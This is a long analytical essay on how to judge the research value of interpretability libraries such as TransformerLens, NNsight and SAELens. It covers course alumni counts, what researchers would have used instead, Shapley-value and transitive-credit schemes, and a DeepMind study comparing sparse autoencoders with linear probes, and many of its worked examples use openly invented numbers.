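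Participants gain other things from a course that may matter more for their research than a tool does. When ARENA 8.0 asked participants what they had gained that was most valuable, they mentioned machine-learning skills 18 times and personal connections 12 times. One wrote that the course helped mainly by providing the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, more than by speeding up the learning. A participant who publishes an interpretability paper a year later may owe it to a collaborator she met during the course.

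Adding the two programmes' figures together can also count the same work twice, because some people attend both. Alumni of ARENA have gone on to MATS, and the participants of ARENA 8.0 included people who had recently finished another AI safety programme. As a hypothetical example, if ARENA alumni had written 10 papers that use TransformerLens and MATS scholars had written 25, with 6 papers on both lists, each programme's figure would be correct but the total would be 29, not 35. A count of alumni needs the same correction. It also needs a rule for assigning credit, since both programmes could otherwise claim as a success someone who first met the library at ARENA and first did research with it at MATS.

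Even when nobody is counted twice, use is a poor guide to dependence, because people tend to keep using the first tool they learn. A researcher who learned TransformerLens at ARENA may choose it for her first project because she already knows its names for the parts of a model, although NNsight would work equally well. If the library disappeared halfway through, she would lose weeks, so in that sense the project depends on it. But if ARENA had taught her a substitute from the start, she might have lost nothing, in which case she uses TransformerLens because the course chose it and not because it has any advantage.

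Habits can also fade. TransformerLens 3.0 deprecates the interface that earlier cohorts learned to use for loading models. The old code still runs, but an alumnus who returns to the library after two years has to relearn part of it, and may try another tool instead.

### Thirty people and one paper

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much exposure to a tool can differ from dependence on it. The example covers 30 people over the two years after they take a course that teaches TransformerLens.

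| Stage | Number (all invented) |
|---|---|
| People taught | 30 |
| Finish the TransformerLens exercises | 25 |
| Go on to do AI safety research | 15 |
| Study the inside of models | 6 |
| Use TransformerLens in a project | 4 |
| Separate projects these four people work on | 3 |
| Projects that become papers | 2 |
| Papers that would have been clearly worse or later without it | 1 |

Each stage is plausible, and none involves a dramatic loss. Yet citing the 30 people as evidence of reliance on the library would mean using a figure thirty times the number of papers that needed it. The unit also changes from people to projects to papers, so a percentage of the people at the top of the table can't be applied to the papers at the bottom.

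Small errors in the rates can produce a large error in the estimate. In the example, 83% of the people taught finish the exercises, 60% of those go on to research, 40% of those study model internals, and 67% of those use TransformerLens. If all four rates were ten percentage points higher, between 7 and 8 people would use it instead of 4. If they were all ten points lower, about 2 would. Nobody has published any of these rates for ARENA, so reasonable guesses could easily give an estimate of use that is wrong by a factor of two, even before considering whether those users depend on the library.

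The course didn't produce all four users either. If two of them already knew TransformerLens or would soon have learned it anyway, the course added only two. The library might still have been essential to the two who would have used it without the course.

The chain understates the tool's influence in one respect, because it leaves out Nanda's argument that an easy tool draws people into the field. One of the six people who study model internals might have chosen the subject because they enjoyed the TransformerLens exercises, then written a good paper with NNsight. The last four rows would not show that influence. The course's organisers, O'Rourke and McDougall, give his argument some support, since they believed that interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because programmes like ARENA had produced so much material for learning it. However, they credited the material rather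 than the library, and they were describing their own course.

The chain also leaves out people who never attend a course. By 2023, more than 300 people had joined the Slack group for studying ARENA's material online. Kaieda found 777 copies of the course repository on GitHub in August 2026. These people have no teachers or timetable, so a smaller share of them probably finish the exercises, but there may be enough of them to contribute more users than the 143 people who came to London.

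### What to ask the alumni

ARENA and MATS could fill most of these gaps with a survey of former participants, sent one and then two years after they finish. It would need about seven questions:

1. Which research projects have you worked on since the programme, including those you abandoned or didn't publish?
2. Who else worked on each one, and where can we find the paper, post or code?
3. What software did you use to run each model and to record or change its activations?
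4. Had you used that software before the programme, did you learn it there, or did you learn it later?
5. If it had not been available, what would you have used, and how would the project have been different?
6. When did you decide to work on this subject, and what would you probably have done otherwise?
7. Which other training programmes have you attended?

The third question names no library, to avoid polite answers, and it lets respondents say they used no such software, which is likely to be common among people who went into evaluations or alignment science. The second and seventh are there to identify duplicate papers and people. The fifth is the only direct question about dependence, and the answers will be rough, because people are bad at estimating how long a project would have taken with tools they have never tried. Asking them to name the substitute first should at least make the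 estimate more concrete.

The organisers should send the same questions to the people who received an offer but couldn't attend, and report how many in each group replied. Alumni who stayed in research have more to say and are more likely to reply, so the organisers should also look up the public work of a random sample of alumni who don't reply.

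## Whether the research would have been done without the tool

Former trainees can report which library they used, but how much it added to their research depends on what they could have used instead, whether another tool or their own code.

### What researchers could use in 2022

Anthropic's interpretability team already had Garcon, the internal tool that inspired TransformerLens. When Elhage and colleagues described it in December 2021, the team was using it for essentially all of its interpretability work. They had built it for models too large to run on one computer, but it also helped with small ones, because it gave every model the same interface and kept models loaded between experiments. The code was only about 1,000 lines long, but it relied heavily on Anthropic's other software and the company kept it private, so outsiders could copy the design but couldn't run the tool.

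Outsiders did have PyTorch's hooks, which are functions that a programmer attaches to parts of a network. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) compare hooks with the NNsight library on a simple experiment. They set three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to a high value, after which the model completes "The truth is the" with "lie". This takes six lines of code with hooks and three with NNsight.

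Having to write three lines of code for a hook is unlikely to make a researcher abandon a project. More of the work goes into finding the right part of each new model, storing activations in a usable form, and checking that the code changes what the researcher meant to change. A researcher who studies one small model does this work once, while someone who compares five families of models does it five times.

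Besides hooks, researchers could use baukit, a small library David Bau released in 2022 for recording and changing activations. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) write in *pyvene* that complex experiments with baukit and similar libraries took expert knowledge and a lot of code. They also complain that researchers often wrote code for a single project, which others then found hard to extend or maintain. Wu and colleagues had a reason to stress these faults because they were introducing a competing library, but Nanda had a similar complaint when he left Anthropic.

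Some researchers evidently managed without TransformerLens even after it came out. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 as examples of researchers writing their own hooks for each experiment. Hooks were good enough for the people who finished these studies, but anyone who tried hooks and gave up would have no paper to cite.

### One interface or exact agreement

In *nnterp*, Dumas (2025) describes a trade-off that users faced once they had a choice of libraries. The first two versions of TransformerLens let a researcher write an experiment once and run it on any supported model, but users had to wait for someone to rewrite each new architecture, and the rewritten model could give slightly different numbers from the original.

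NNsight runs the original HuggingFace code, so its outputs match HuggingFace's exactly and new models work immediately. But HuggingFace models don't share a naming scheme. GPT-2's layers are at `model.transformer.h` and Llama's are at `model.model.layers`, so an experiment written for one fails on the other until the researcher changes the names.

The numerical differences were usually small. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a test of Mixtral at reduced precision in which the errors in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. Errors of that size would hardly matter to a researcher studying a gap of several points between two answers. However, Mixtral sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, and a tiny error can change which ones it uses. The outputs may then differ much more.

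Speed gave users little reason to prefer one library over another. In a benchmark by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B, while baukit, pyvene and NNsight took between 4 and 6 seconds. They think the difference comes from converting the weights to a standard format. After loading, swapping activations took about a third of a second with any of the four. With GPT-2 XL, TransformerLens took nearly three times as long as the others, but that was only 0.2 seconds. They conclude that researchers with their own hardware should choose by ease of use, features and fit with existing code.

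Using HuggingFace's code directly can also lead to errors that are harder to notice. In version 4.54 of HuggingFace's transformers library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return their activations directly instead of inside a tuple, a kind of list. Code that asked for the first item of the tuple could then pick out the activations of the first text in a batch, with no error message. Dumas says this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, though he doesn't give a number.

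Dumas's library, nnterp, is a thin layer over NNsight that gives corresponding parts of more than 50 models the same names. It also runs tests whenever it loads a model, which caught the change in version 4.54 on the first day. Dumas warns that the tests are only sanity checks. Access to attention patterns, for example, requires a slower version of the model and may break if HuggingFace renames a variable.

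TransformerLens 3 now has a similar design, keeping its common names but putting them on top of HuggingFace's code. Older versions rescaled and centred a model's weights on loading, which makes some analyses easier without changing the token that the model ranks first. Version 3 leaves the weights alone unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, researchers who want to divide a logit among the parts of the model that produced it should turn the mode on, because the raw weights give wrong answers, while those who need the same logits as HuggingFace should leave it off.

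Most users can move to version 3 of TransformerLens with little work. In the migration guide's example, the user changes the import and the loading call and adds one line to restore the old processing of weights. The move is harder for people who split a model across several graphics processors (GPUs), because version 3 dropped that option and the maintainers had not settled on a replacement.

nnterp now offers much the same thing as TransformerLens, so a project that starts today would probably lose much less without TransformerLens than one that started in 2022 would have.

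### Why later substitutes say little about 2022

The dates in the table matter most for projects that are already finished. *FlexModel* (Choi, Asif and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool of the same name for models too large for one GPU.

| Option | Available to outsiders from | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | Before 2022 | Writing and checking code for each model |
| baukit | 2022 | More code for complex experiments |
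| TransformerLens 1 and 2 | 2022 | Waiting for new models; small numerical differences |
| NNsight | 2023 | Different names in different models |
| FlexModel | 2023 | Much slower runs when it copies activations off the GPUs |
| pyvene | 2024 | Less efficient computation |
| nnterp | 2025 | Relies on NNsight and on HuggingFace's internal names |
| TransformerLens 3 | 2026 | Choosing which weights to use; no multi-GPU option at release |

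For someone who started a project with TransformerLens in early 2023, the realistic alternatives were hooks and baukit. She might say today that she could have used NNsight, but that is true only of her next project.

Some of the later tools may also owe their existence to the earlier ones. Dumas built nnterp to combine the consistency of TransformerLens with the exactness of NNsight, and it can't run without NNsight. The part of the *Interpreto* library that finds concepts in activations also needs NNsight. Choi and colleagues introduce FlexModel partly by listing the shortcomings of TransformerLens, including its limited support for models spread over several GPUs. If TransformerLens had never existed, some of these projects might have taken another form, or found fewer people who already knew why they wanted such a tool. We therefore can't assume that all of its present substitutes would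 exist without it.

NNsight would probably have appeared even without TransformerLens. Bau, who wrote baukit, also co-authored NNsight, and one of its main aims is to let researchers run experiments remotely on models too large for their own machines, which TransformerLens was not built to do. TransformerLens may even have delayed some substitutes by making them less urgent. In that case, without it, researchers would have had worse tools for a few years until a similar library appeared.

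### A funder's estimate of added value

Funders have to guess, before a tool exists, what would happen without it. In *Train great open-source sparse autoencoders*, McGrath asked Manifund's donors for $10,000 for computing. He wanted to find the best way to train sparse autoencoders, publish a report on it, and release a set for GPT-2 small and then for larger models. Nanda gave $4,000.

Nanda thought the research on training methods would be highly valuable, because people were proposing many new methods with very uneven rigour and few were replicating or combining them. He was less enthusiastic about the sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's interpretability team was looking into similar questions and hoped to release its own autoencoders at some point, so McGrath might duplicate its work. Nanda still thought it would be nice to have some available, especially if they came out soon.

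If DeepMind was going to release a good set of sparse autoencoders anyway, the main effect of a grant for another set was to make one available months earlier. Nanda worked at DeepMind, so he could judge this better than most donors. DeepMind later released Gemma Scope, but it covers only Gemma models, so it couldn't replace everything McGrath had planned.

The $4,000 is at best a rough estimate of what the project would add. Nanda wrote that he hadn't thought hard about the amount and was unsure how good McGrath was at engineering. He offered to give more if the work on training methods needed it. He also disclosed that McGrath's collaborator, Bloom, was in his MATS extension programme and that his own scholars stood to benefit. Someone later asked on the page how the project was progressing, but nobody answered, so there is no public result to check his judgement against.

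Nanda gave different reasons for funding TransformerLens 3. He wrote on Manifund that open tools speed up the work of people outside big organisations, and that he had often heard complaints about the problem Meyer wanted to fix. He mentioned no other group that was about to fix it, which, by the reasoning he applied to McGrath, made the grant more likely to add something.

### Counting added projects and saved hours

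Suppose that 100 projects used a tool. Without it, 80 of them would have gone ahead with a substitute, at a cost of 40 extra hours each, and the other 20 would not have happened. (All the numbers in this section's calculations are invented.) The tool then added

100 − 80 = 20 projects

and saved

80 × 40 = 3,200 hours

If 100 users each ran one project with a tool, and only 50 of those projects would have gone ahead without it, at 100 extra hours each, then the tool added 50 projects and saved 5,000 hours on the other 50. With the same 100 users, the tool's effect would be very different if many more or far fewer projects would have gone ahead without it.

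The count of 20 added projects also doesn't subtract the work the researchers would have done instead. If half of them would have done equally good alignment research outside interpretability, the tool added 20 projects to interpretability but only about 10 to alignment research as a whole.

The 3,200 hours depend on each of the 80 teams working alone. If the tool had never existed, one of the teams might have published its code. Suppose the first ten teams spend 40 extra hours each, and the other 70 then adopt the published code and lose only five hours each:

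10 × 40 + 70 × 5 = 750 hours

Some of the 20 missing projects might then go ahead too. Asking each author how long it would have taken to write the code can therefore overstate the loss to the field as a whole.

### Output before and after a release

One could estimate how many projects the tool added by comparing the change in the number of interpretability papers after TransformerLens came out with the change in an area where researchers couldn't use it. Suppose interpretability went from 50 papers a year to 200, while the comparison area went from 100 to 200. If interpretability would also have doubled without the library, it would have reached 100 papers, and the estimated effect is 100. If it would instead have gained 100 papers, as the other area did, it would have reached 150, and the estimated effect is 50. These four counts aren't enough to tell which assumption is better. Counts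 from more years before the release would help, but interpretability research on language models was too new in 2022 to have many.

The main confounder is the field's growth. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that mechanistic interpretability was tiny when he got into it, and compared joining it to joining a fast-growing startup. ChatGPT came out in the same year as TransformerLens, and Choi and colleagues link the rise of such models to growing interest in how they work. The comparison area would need the same surge of interest but no access to the library. Research on interpreting image models probably gained less interest from ChatGPT, while research on prompting gained a lot but may have lost people to interpretability. No comparison area could separate the library's effect from that of the tutorials and lists of open problems that Nanda published alongside it.

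A more promising version would replace the single release date with the many dates on which TransformerLens began to support particular models. Someone could count the studies of each model before and after that date, and compare them with studies of models not yet supported. But users ask for the models they already want to study, so maintainers are likely to add those first, and many of the papers would have been written anyway. Version 3 reduces this problem by adding many architectures at once, presumably including some that nobody had asked for. However, NNsight already covered them, so the result would apply to 2026 and not to 2022.

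### Breaks, switches and direct questions

If researchers depend on a tool, their work should suffer when it breaks or nobody maintains it. A backlog of changes to TransformerLens had built up before Meyer took over in April 2024, so one could check whether its users' projects slowed down in that period. But substitutes were appearing at the same time. Wu and colleagues published pyvene in March 2024 and the NNsight preprint followed in July, so a fall in work with TransformerLens could mean that its users were stuck or that they had found something better. Users can also keep an old version that still works, and then their output wouldn't fall even if they depended on the library completely.

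HuggingFace's version 4.54 is a cleaner case, because the change was sudden and unrelated to interest in interpretability. But a silent bug leads to wrong results before it leads to fewer papers, so the evidence is more likely to be in corrections and repaired code. Any break also reflects the disruption of losing a tool halfway through a project, which is usually more disruptive than never having had the tool, since the researcher has to replace code that already worked.

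Public code can show researchers switching tools. If a project removes TransformerLens from its requirements and adds NNsight, the code changes made during the switch give a rough idea of how much work it took. But people choose whether to switch, and those who do probably find it easy or have a strong reason, such as needing a model that TransformerLens doesn't support. Switching may therefore take them much less work than it would take the people who stayed. Many researchers also change tools between projects, which leaves no record of the switch in either repository.

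Of these methods, only asking researchers directly can address a particular project, but the answers depend heavily on who replies. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) tested a European service for running NNsight experiments on shared computers. Participants often rated NNsight above TransformerLens, mainly because it can run experiments remotely and fits into ordinary PyTorch code.

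However, Heithoff and colleagues picked the 16 participants from 29 applicants partly because they needed heavy computing, and the service worked through NNsight. People who need remote computing will prefer the library that offers it. The comparison also shows which tool the participants liked better, not what they would have done with only one of them.

Larson announced a survey of TransformerLens users in April 2026. It could ask what they would have used instead, but current users are the most likely to answer. The survey will mostly miss people who left for another tool and people who gave up on interpretability because the tools were too hard to use. A random sample of published authors would reach the first group but not the second, because people who never started a project don't appear in any list of authors. The survey should also name the year of each project and list only the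 tools that existed then, so that nobody offers a 2025 library as a substitute for a 2022 one.

### What coding agents may change

Coding agents could make substitutes much less work to write, because hooks and caches are small, well-documented pieces of code. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Nanda (2025) advises newcomers to understand the core techniques well enough to code them on GPT-2 small, and says it's fine if they need a lot of help from a language model. He also mentions that one of his MATS scholars took a day to make a working GPT-5 agent that finds differences between models. This suggests that research software has become quicker to write, but it is one anecdote about a different kind of tool, and Nanda doesn't say how long the scholar would have needed without AI.

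Suppose that agents cut the extra work in the earlier example from 40 hours per project to 10, and that 15 of the 20 missing projects would then go ahead without the tool. The tool would add only 5 projects and save 95 × 10 = 950 hours, though its number of users might not change.

Agents can also make libraries easier to use and maintain. Nanda recommends giving a language model the source code of the library one is using so that the model can help more, and he still counts running experiments with an interpretability library among the basics. Larson is working on a tool that has Claude draft the code for supporting a new architecture. If agents reduce the work of using and maintaining TransformerLens as much as they reduce the work of replacing it, researchers may have no more reason to do without it than before.

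The checking that a shared library gets may also be harder to replace than its code. The bugs that followed version 4.54 came from code that ran without errors, and an agent can produce such code quickly. A shared library has tests and many users who may notice a mistake, while code that an agent writes for one project has no such users, and no tests unless the researcher adds them. The researcher would then either use some of the time saved on writing to check the code, or skip the checks and risk a wrong result.

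Nobody seems to have measured how long interpretability researchers take to write a substitute for TransformerLens with a coding agent. A trial would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could be given the same task, assigned at random to use TransformerLens or plain PyTorch, with or without a coding agent, and timed until they reach a correct result. That would replace the invented 40 hours with a measured figure, at least for tasks of that kind. It would not show how many projects would never have started without the tool, because everyone in the trial has already agreed to do the task.

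## How to divide credit between a tool and the research done with it

Even if we knew exactly how much worse a paper would have been without TransformerLens, we still wouldn't know how much credit the library should get, because the project needed other things too. An interpretability paper on Gemma-2 might need Google to release the model, the TransformerLens maintainers to provide the library, a donor to pay for the computing, a mentor at MATS to suggest the question, and the authors to do the research. All five can truthfully say they helped make the paper possible, but if they all list it among their results, anyone adding up those results will count it five times.

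This is a particular problem for a funder who supports several of these inputs. Suppose a funder pays for a library, a computing grant and a training programme, and the report on each one lists the same ten papers. Adding up the reports gives 30 papers. Removing the duplicates corrects the total to ten, but the funder still doesn't know how much each grant contributed to the papers.

People who count publications have long had a similar problem dividing credit among co-authors. The review *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) includes methods that divide a credit of 1 among a paper's authors. In one of them, the authors state who did which kinds of work, and each author's share depends on the weights given to those kinds. But such a method gives no credit to a library whose makers aren't among the authors. Crediting the library with every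 paper that used it is the opposite extreme.

### Three inputs and one project

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher R studies an open model M with a tool T. With all three, the project is worth 1. With R and M alone, it is worth 0.6, because R has to write her own code and runs fewer experiments. Without R or without M, there is no project, so the value is 0.

The obvious way to value an input is to remove it and look at the loss. Removing R loses 1, removing M loses 1, and removing T loses 0.4:

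1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4

The project is worth only 1, so the total is far too high. R and M can achieve 0.6 together without the third input, but neither can achieve it without the other, so the sum counts that 0.6 twice. The other 0.4 requires all three inputs, so the sum counts it three times.

Each loss is correct on its own, but adding the losses together is a mistake. A funder deciding whether to keep T going should use the 0.4, since R and M will be there either way.

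In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result so that the shares add up to the whole. Imagine that the inputs arrive one at a time, and credit each with what it adds to those already present. The amounts depend on the order of arrival, so the Shapley value of an input is the average of what it adds over all possible orders. Three inputs have six:

| Order of arrival | R adds | M adds | T adds |
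|---|---|---|---|
| R, M, T | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| R, T, M | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| M, R, T | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| M, T, R | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T, R, M | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T, M, R | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Average (total ÷ 6) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.13 |

Apart from rounding, the shares add up to 1. T adds something only when it arrives last, which happens in two of the six orders. If s is what the project would have been worth without the tool, T's share is therefore

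(1 − s) / 3

With s = 0.6, this gives 0.13. The share falls to 0.03 if the project would have been worth 0.9 without T, and rises to 0.30 if it would have been worth only 0.1. The example assumes the 0.6, but in a real case somebody would have to estimate what would have happened without the tool, and averaging over orders adds no evidence about that. A figure such as 0.13 can also make a guess look like a measurement, an error that Malviya-Thakur and colleagues call false precision.

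The share also depends on which inputs are listed. If somebody adds computing as a fourth input without which nothing works, T arrives last in only a quarter of the orders, and its share drops from 0.13 to 0.10 although the tool is as useful as before. Listing an indispensable co-author separately would have the same effect.

If the three-input example also included a second tool that could do T's job equally well, removing T would lose nothing, yet the Shapley value would still give each tool about 0.03. That may be a fair way to recognise the two teams, but it doesn't estimate how much research would have been lost without one of them.

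Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh (2026), in *From Citations to Contributions*, wanted to divide a paper's credit between its own ideas and the works it cites. They regard the Shapley value as the standard solution in principle, but calculating it requires knowing how valuable the paper would have been with every possible subset of its references. Ten inputs would have 1,024 combinations, and we can observe only the one used in the published paper.

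### Passing credit down the chain

Daniel Katz, then at the US National Science Foundation, suggested asking authors for the shares. Katz (2014), in *Transitive Credit as a Means to Address Social and Technological Concerns*, hoped that better recognition would encourage people to build more software and data for others. Under his scheme, whoever releases a paper or program also registers a list of the people and products that contributed to it, with a percentage for each. Credit passes to the people and products on that list, and then from each product to the contributors on its own list.

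Katz and Smith (2014), in *Implementing Transitive Credit with JSON-LD*, give an example. The list for a program assigns 50% to its lead developer, 20% and 10% to two other developers, and 5% to each of four libraries that the program needs. The author of a paper then assigns 25% of the paper's credit to the program, so the lead developer receives

0.25 × 0.50 = 12.5%

of the credit for the paper. If a later paper assigns 10% to the first one, the lead developer also receives 0.10 × 12.5% = 1.25% of the later paper.

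Each of the four libraries receives 0.25 × 0.05 = 1.25% of the first paper, even if its author has never heard of them. This could help credit tools that other tools depend on. If the list for circuit-tracer gave a share to TransformerLens, people who run circuit-tracer with its default settings would credit TransformerLens without knowing that they use it. Each paper's shares also add up to 100%, which prevents double counting. According to AcaWiki's summary of Katz's article, the same records would make it easy to find work affected by a bug. They would have been useful after the silent errors that followed HuggingFace's version 4.54.

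But the percentages are a matter of opinion. Katz and Smith admit that their way of assigning them is rough, and they leave each discipline to decide questions such as whether developers matter more than libraries. In *Measuring Contributions*, Katz (2015) tried to derive numbers from the roles that a paper's contributors already report. He gave a lead contributor three times the weight of a supporting one, so one of each would get 75% and 25% of the credit for a role. He called both this weighting and his assumption that all roles are equally important debatable. Giving a lead twice the weight would be just as easy to defend, and would change the split to 67% and 33%.

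Authors could also use the percentages to do favours. A MATS scholar may find it awkward to give only 2% to a library her mentor wrote, but would feel no such pressure over a stranger's equally useful library. Because the shares add up to 100%, any credit authors give to a tool reduces their own, so they have a reason to give little to people they don't know.

Katz and Smith's sample list for their own article shows how hard this would be to police. They give themselves 25% each, Katz's earlier article 30%, a blog post by Smith 15% and one of Smith's programs 4%. The remaining 1% goes to James Howison, whom they thank for discussions. The list is only an illustration. Their article did build on their earlier work, so the figures may be fair, but an outsider can't tell whether they are.

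Researchers sometimes disagree even about whether to cite a work. *On credit attribution and research software* (2026) is one party's account of a dispute in lattice QCD, a branch of physics that relies on large simulations. Researchers preparing a journal paper were asked to cite a particular work and replied that they saw no reason to. The wider dispute went to mediators and a committee, though the author never saw what the other side had submitted to the committee. Requiring the two sides to agree on percentages of credit would have added another point of disagreement.

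Transitive credit has made little progress since 2014. *Software Citation Implementation Challenges* (2019) describes the idea as valuable but outside its scope. Katz (2019), in *Contribution vs Credit vs Authorship for software*, was still asking how to record the value of each contribution and add the values up. Brown and colleagues wrote in the 2026 version of their study that nobody had yet solved the problem. They think projects would first have to publish citation details for themselves and their direct dependencies.

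Part of this could be automated. The Software Sustainability Institute notes that tools for the language R can already analyse a package's dependencies, though it is unclear whether such methods will spread. Mockus would like a global "bill of materials" that links every paper to the software it used. That would provide the lists needed for transitive credit, but somebody would still have to choose the percentages.

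Ebrahimi and colleagues give that job to language models. A model divides a paper's credit among its sections, then among the paragraphs of each section, and finally between the paper's own ideas and the passages about other people's work. References in the same passage share its credit equally. With invented numbers, suppose the methods section gets 20% of the credit, its paragraph on software gets 10% of that, and a sentence citing TransformerLens and PyTorch gets half of the paragraph's share. Each library then receives

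0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.5%

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the scores with human judgements on 50 papers. Some small models did reasonably well, but counting how often a paper cites each reference was not good enough.

Authors have less opportunity to do favours if they don't decide how credit is divided. But the scores reflect how important a passage seems, so a library that works may score low because authors rarely write much about it, and it gets no credit if they don't cite it.

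### When a popular method disappoints

Papers differ enormously in worth, but so far each has counted as 1, and the only difficulty has been how to divide that credit. Counts of use at best measure the amount of research, and a tool can increase that amount without making alignment research much more useful.

A 2025 interpretability study was a good test of how to divide credit between a tool and the research done with it. Many researchers had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders (SAEs), often using SAELens and Neuronpedia. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs helped detect harmful requests to a chat model, a task that matters outside interpretability.

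The team compared classifiers that used SAE features with ordinary linear probes, which work directly on the activations. They trained the classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, using the activations of a Gemma 2 model. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, and some harmless ones only looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful question. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

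The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, a classifier did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Partly because other teams had also reported negative results, Smith and colleagues gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They didn't conclude that SAEs are useless. SAEs had helped them notice flaws in their own data, such as formatting differences that gave away which prompts were harmful, though they thought they could plausibly have found these flaws by other means. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a similar experience, in which promising results for SAEs repeatedly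 disappeared once the researchers found a strong, simple method to compare them with.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that DeepMind's experiment doesn't test whether SAEs break activations down into meaningful concepts. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not help classifiers much on unfamiliar prompts. He thought the result showed a limitation of interpretability in general, on a task where there was never a strong reason to expect it to help. A member of the DeepMind team answered that this test was only one of several reasons for the change of priorities, and that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, good uses shouldn't be so hard to find.

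Marks expects interpretability to be more useful where researchers can't get the data to isolate a problem. He used SAE features to stop an occupation classifier from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, which made him less confident that his method would succeed on harder problems. Researchers have continued to argue since 2025 about whether SAEs can beat simple methods at other tasks.

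Who is right affects how we should value each tool, even though its past usage figures are the same either way. If the problem lies with SAEs, much of the research done with SAELens is worth less than people had hoped, but TransformerLens is hardly affected, since linear probes also need the activations it records. If Marks is right that the result is about interpretability in general, it counts against the research done with either library.

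Heavy use of SAE tools may mean that they drew effort towards a weak method. A newcomer choosing a first project will naturally prefer a method with a well-documented library and a website full of examples. Nanda argues that good tools bring people into a field, but some of those people might have done more useful work on something else. People also had other reasons to work on SAEs, since DeepMind itself had released Gemma Scope and many hoped that SAEs would transform interpretability.

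The tools may also have helped the field find the weakness sooner. Smith and colleagues point out that anyone can type a sentence into Neuronpedia and see that the features that activate don't perfectly match clear explanations. If every team had trained its own SAEs with private code, people could more easily have blamed a poor result on that team's mistakes. Tasks that SAEs failed can also become tests for later SAEs, as an experiment on making models forget information did in SAEBench. A careful negative result is valuable in itself, and it adds as much to a tool's usage figures as a positive one.

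Both effects can operate at once. Suppose that without shared tools, 30 projects a year would have used SAEs, and it would have taken the field four years, and so 120 projects, to see their limits. With the tools, it takes only two years. If the tools raise the number of projects to 50 a year, it takes 100 projects, 20 fewer than without them. If they raise it to 80 a year, it takes 160, which is 40 more. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore anything else the projects achieved.) In this example, the tools look more successful in the second case because more projects use them, even though they did harm.

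There isn't enough evidence to say which effect was larger for SAELens and Neuronpedia. DeepMind's study doesn't help much, because the company trained its own SAEs and could probably have run the test without either tool. It would help more to find out which tools the outside critics of SAEs used, and whether they could have done their studies without those tools.

### Claims that use data can support

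A funder or tool maker can defend some claims with use data alone, provided that somebody has checked the data.

| Claim | Is use data enough? | What the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| At least this many public research projects ran the tool | Yes | A check of the projects' code |
| People with no connection to its makers use it | Yes | The names of the teams, and a check for shared authors and mentors |
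| More research projects use it than last year | Yes | Two counts by the same rules, without coursework or automated copies |
| Projects depended on it | No | Evidence of what the researchers would have used instead, and at what cost |
| It led to research that would not otherwise exist | No | An estimate of what the whole field would have done without it |
| It deserves a certain share of the credit | No | An agreed list of inputs and an agreed way to weigh them |
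| It made alignment research better | No | A judgement of the results, including comparisons with simpler methods |

"Our library contributed to 200 papers" is a risky way to report use, because readers can take "contributed to" in any of these senses. "Researchers ran our library for at least 200 papers" is duller but much easier to defend. (The number is invented.)

A funder who pays for several inputs can avoid double counting by publishing one list of papers and marking which grants supported each. The funder then wouldn't need to invent percentages to divide the credit.

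Usage data can also cast doubt on a claim that a tool helped other people's research. If only the tool's makers have run it, it probably hasn't helped others much. There are exceptions, such as Garcon, which outsiders couldn't run but which inspired TransformerLens.
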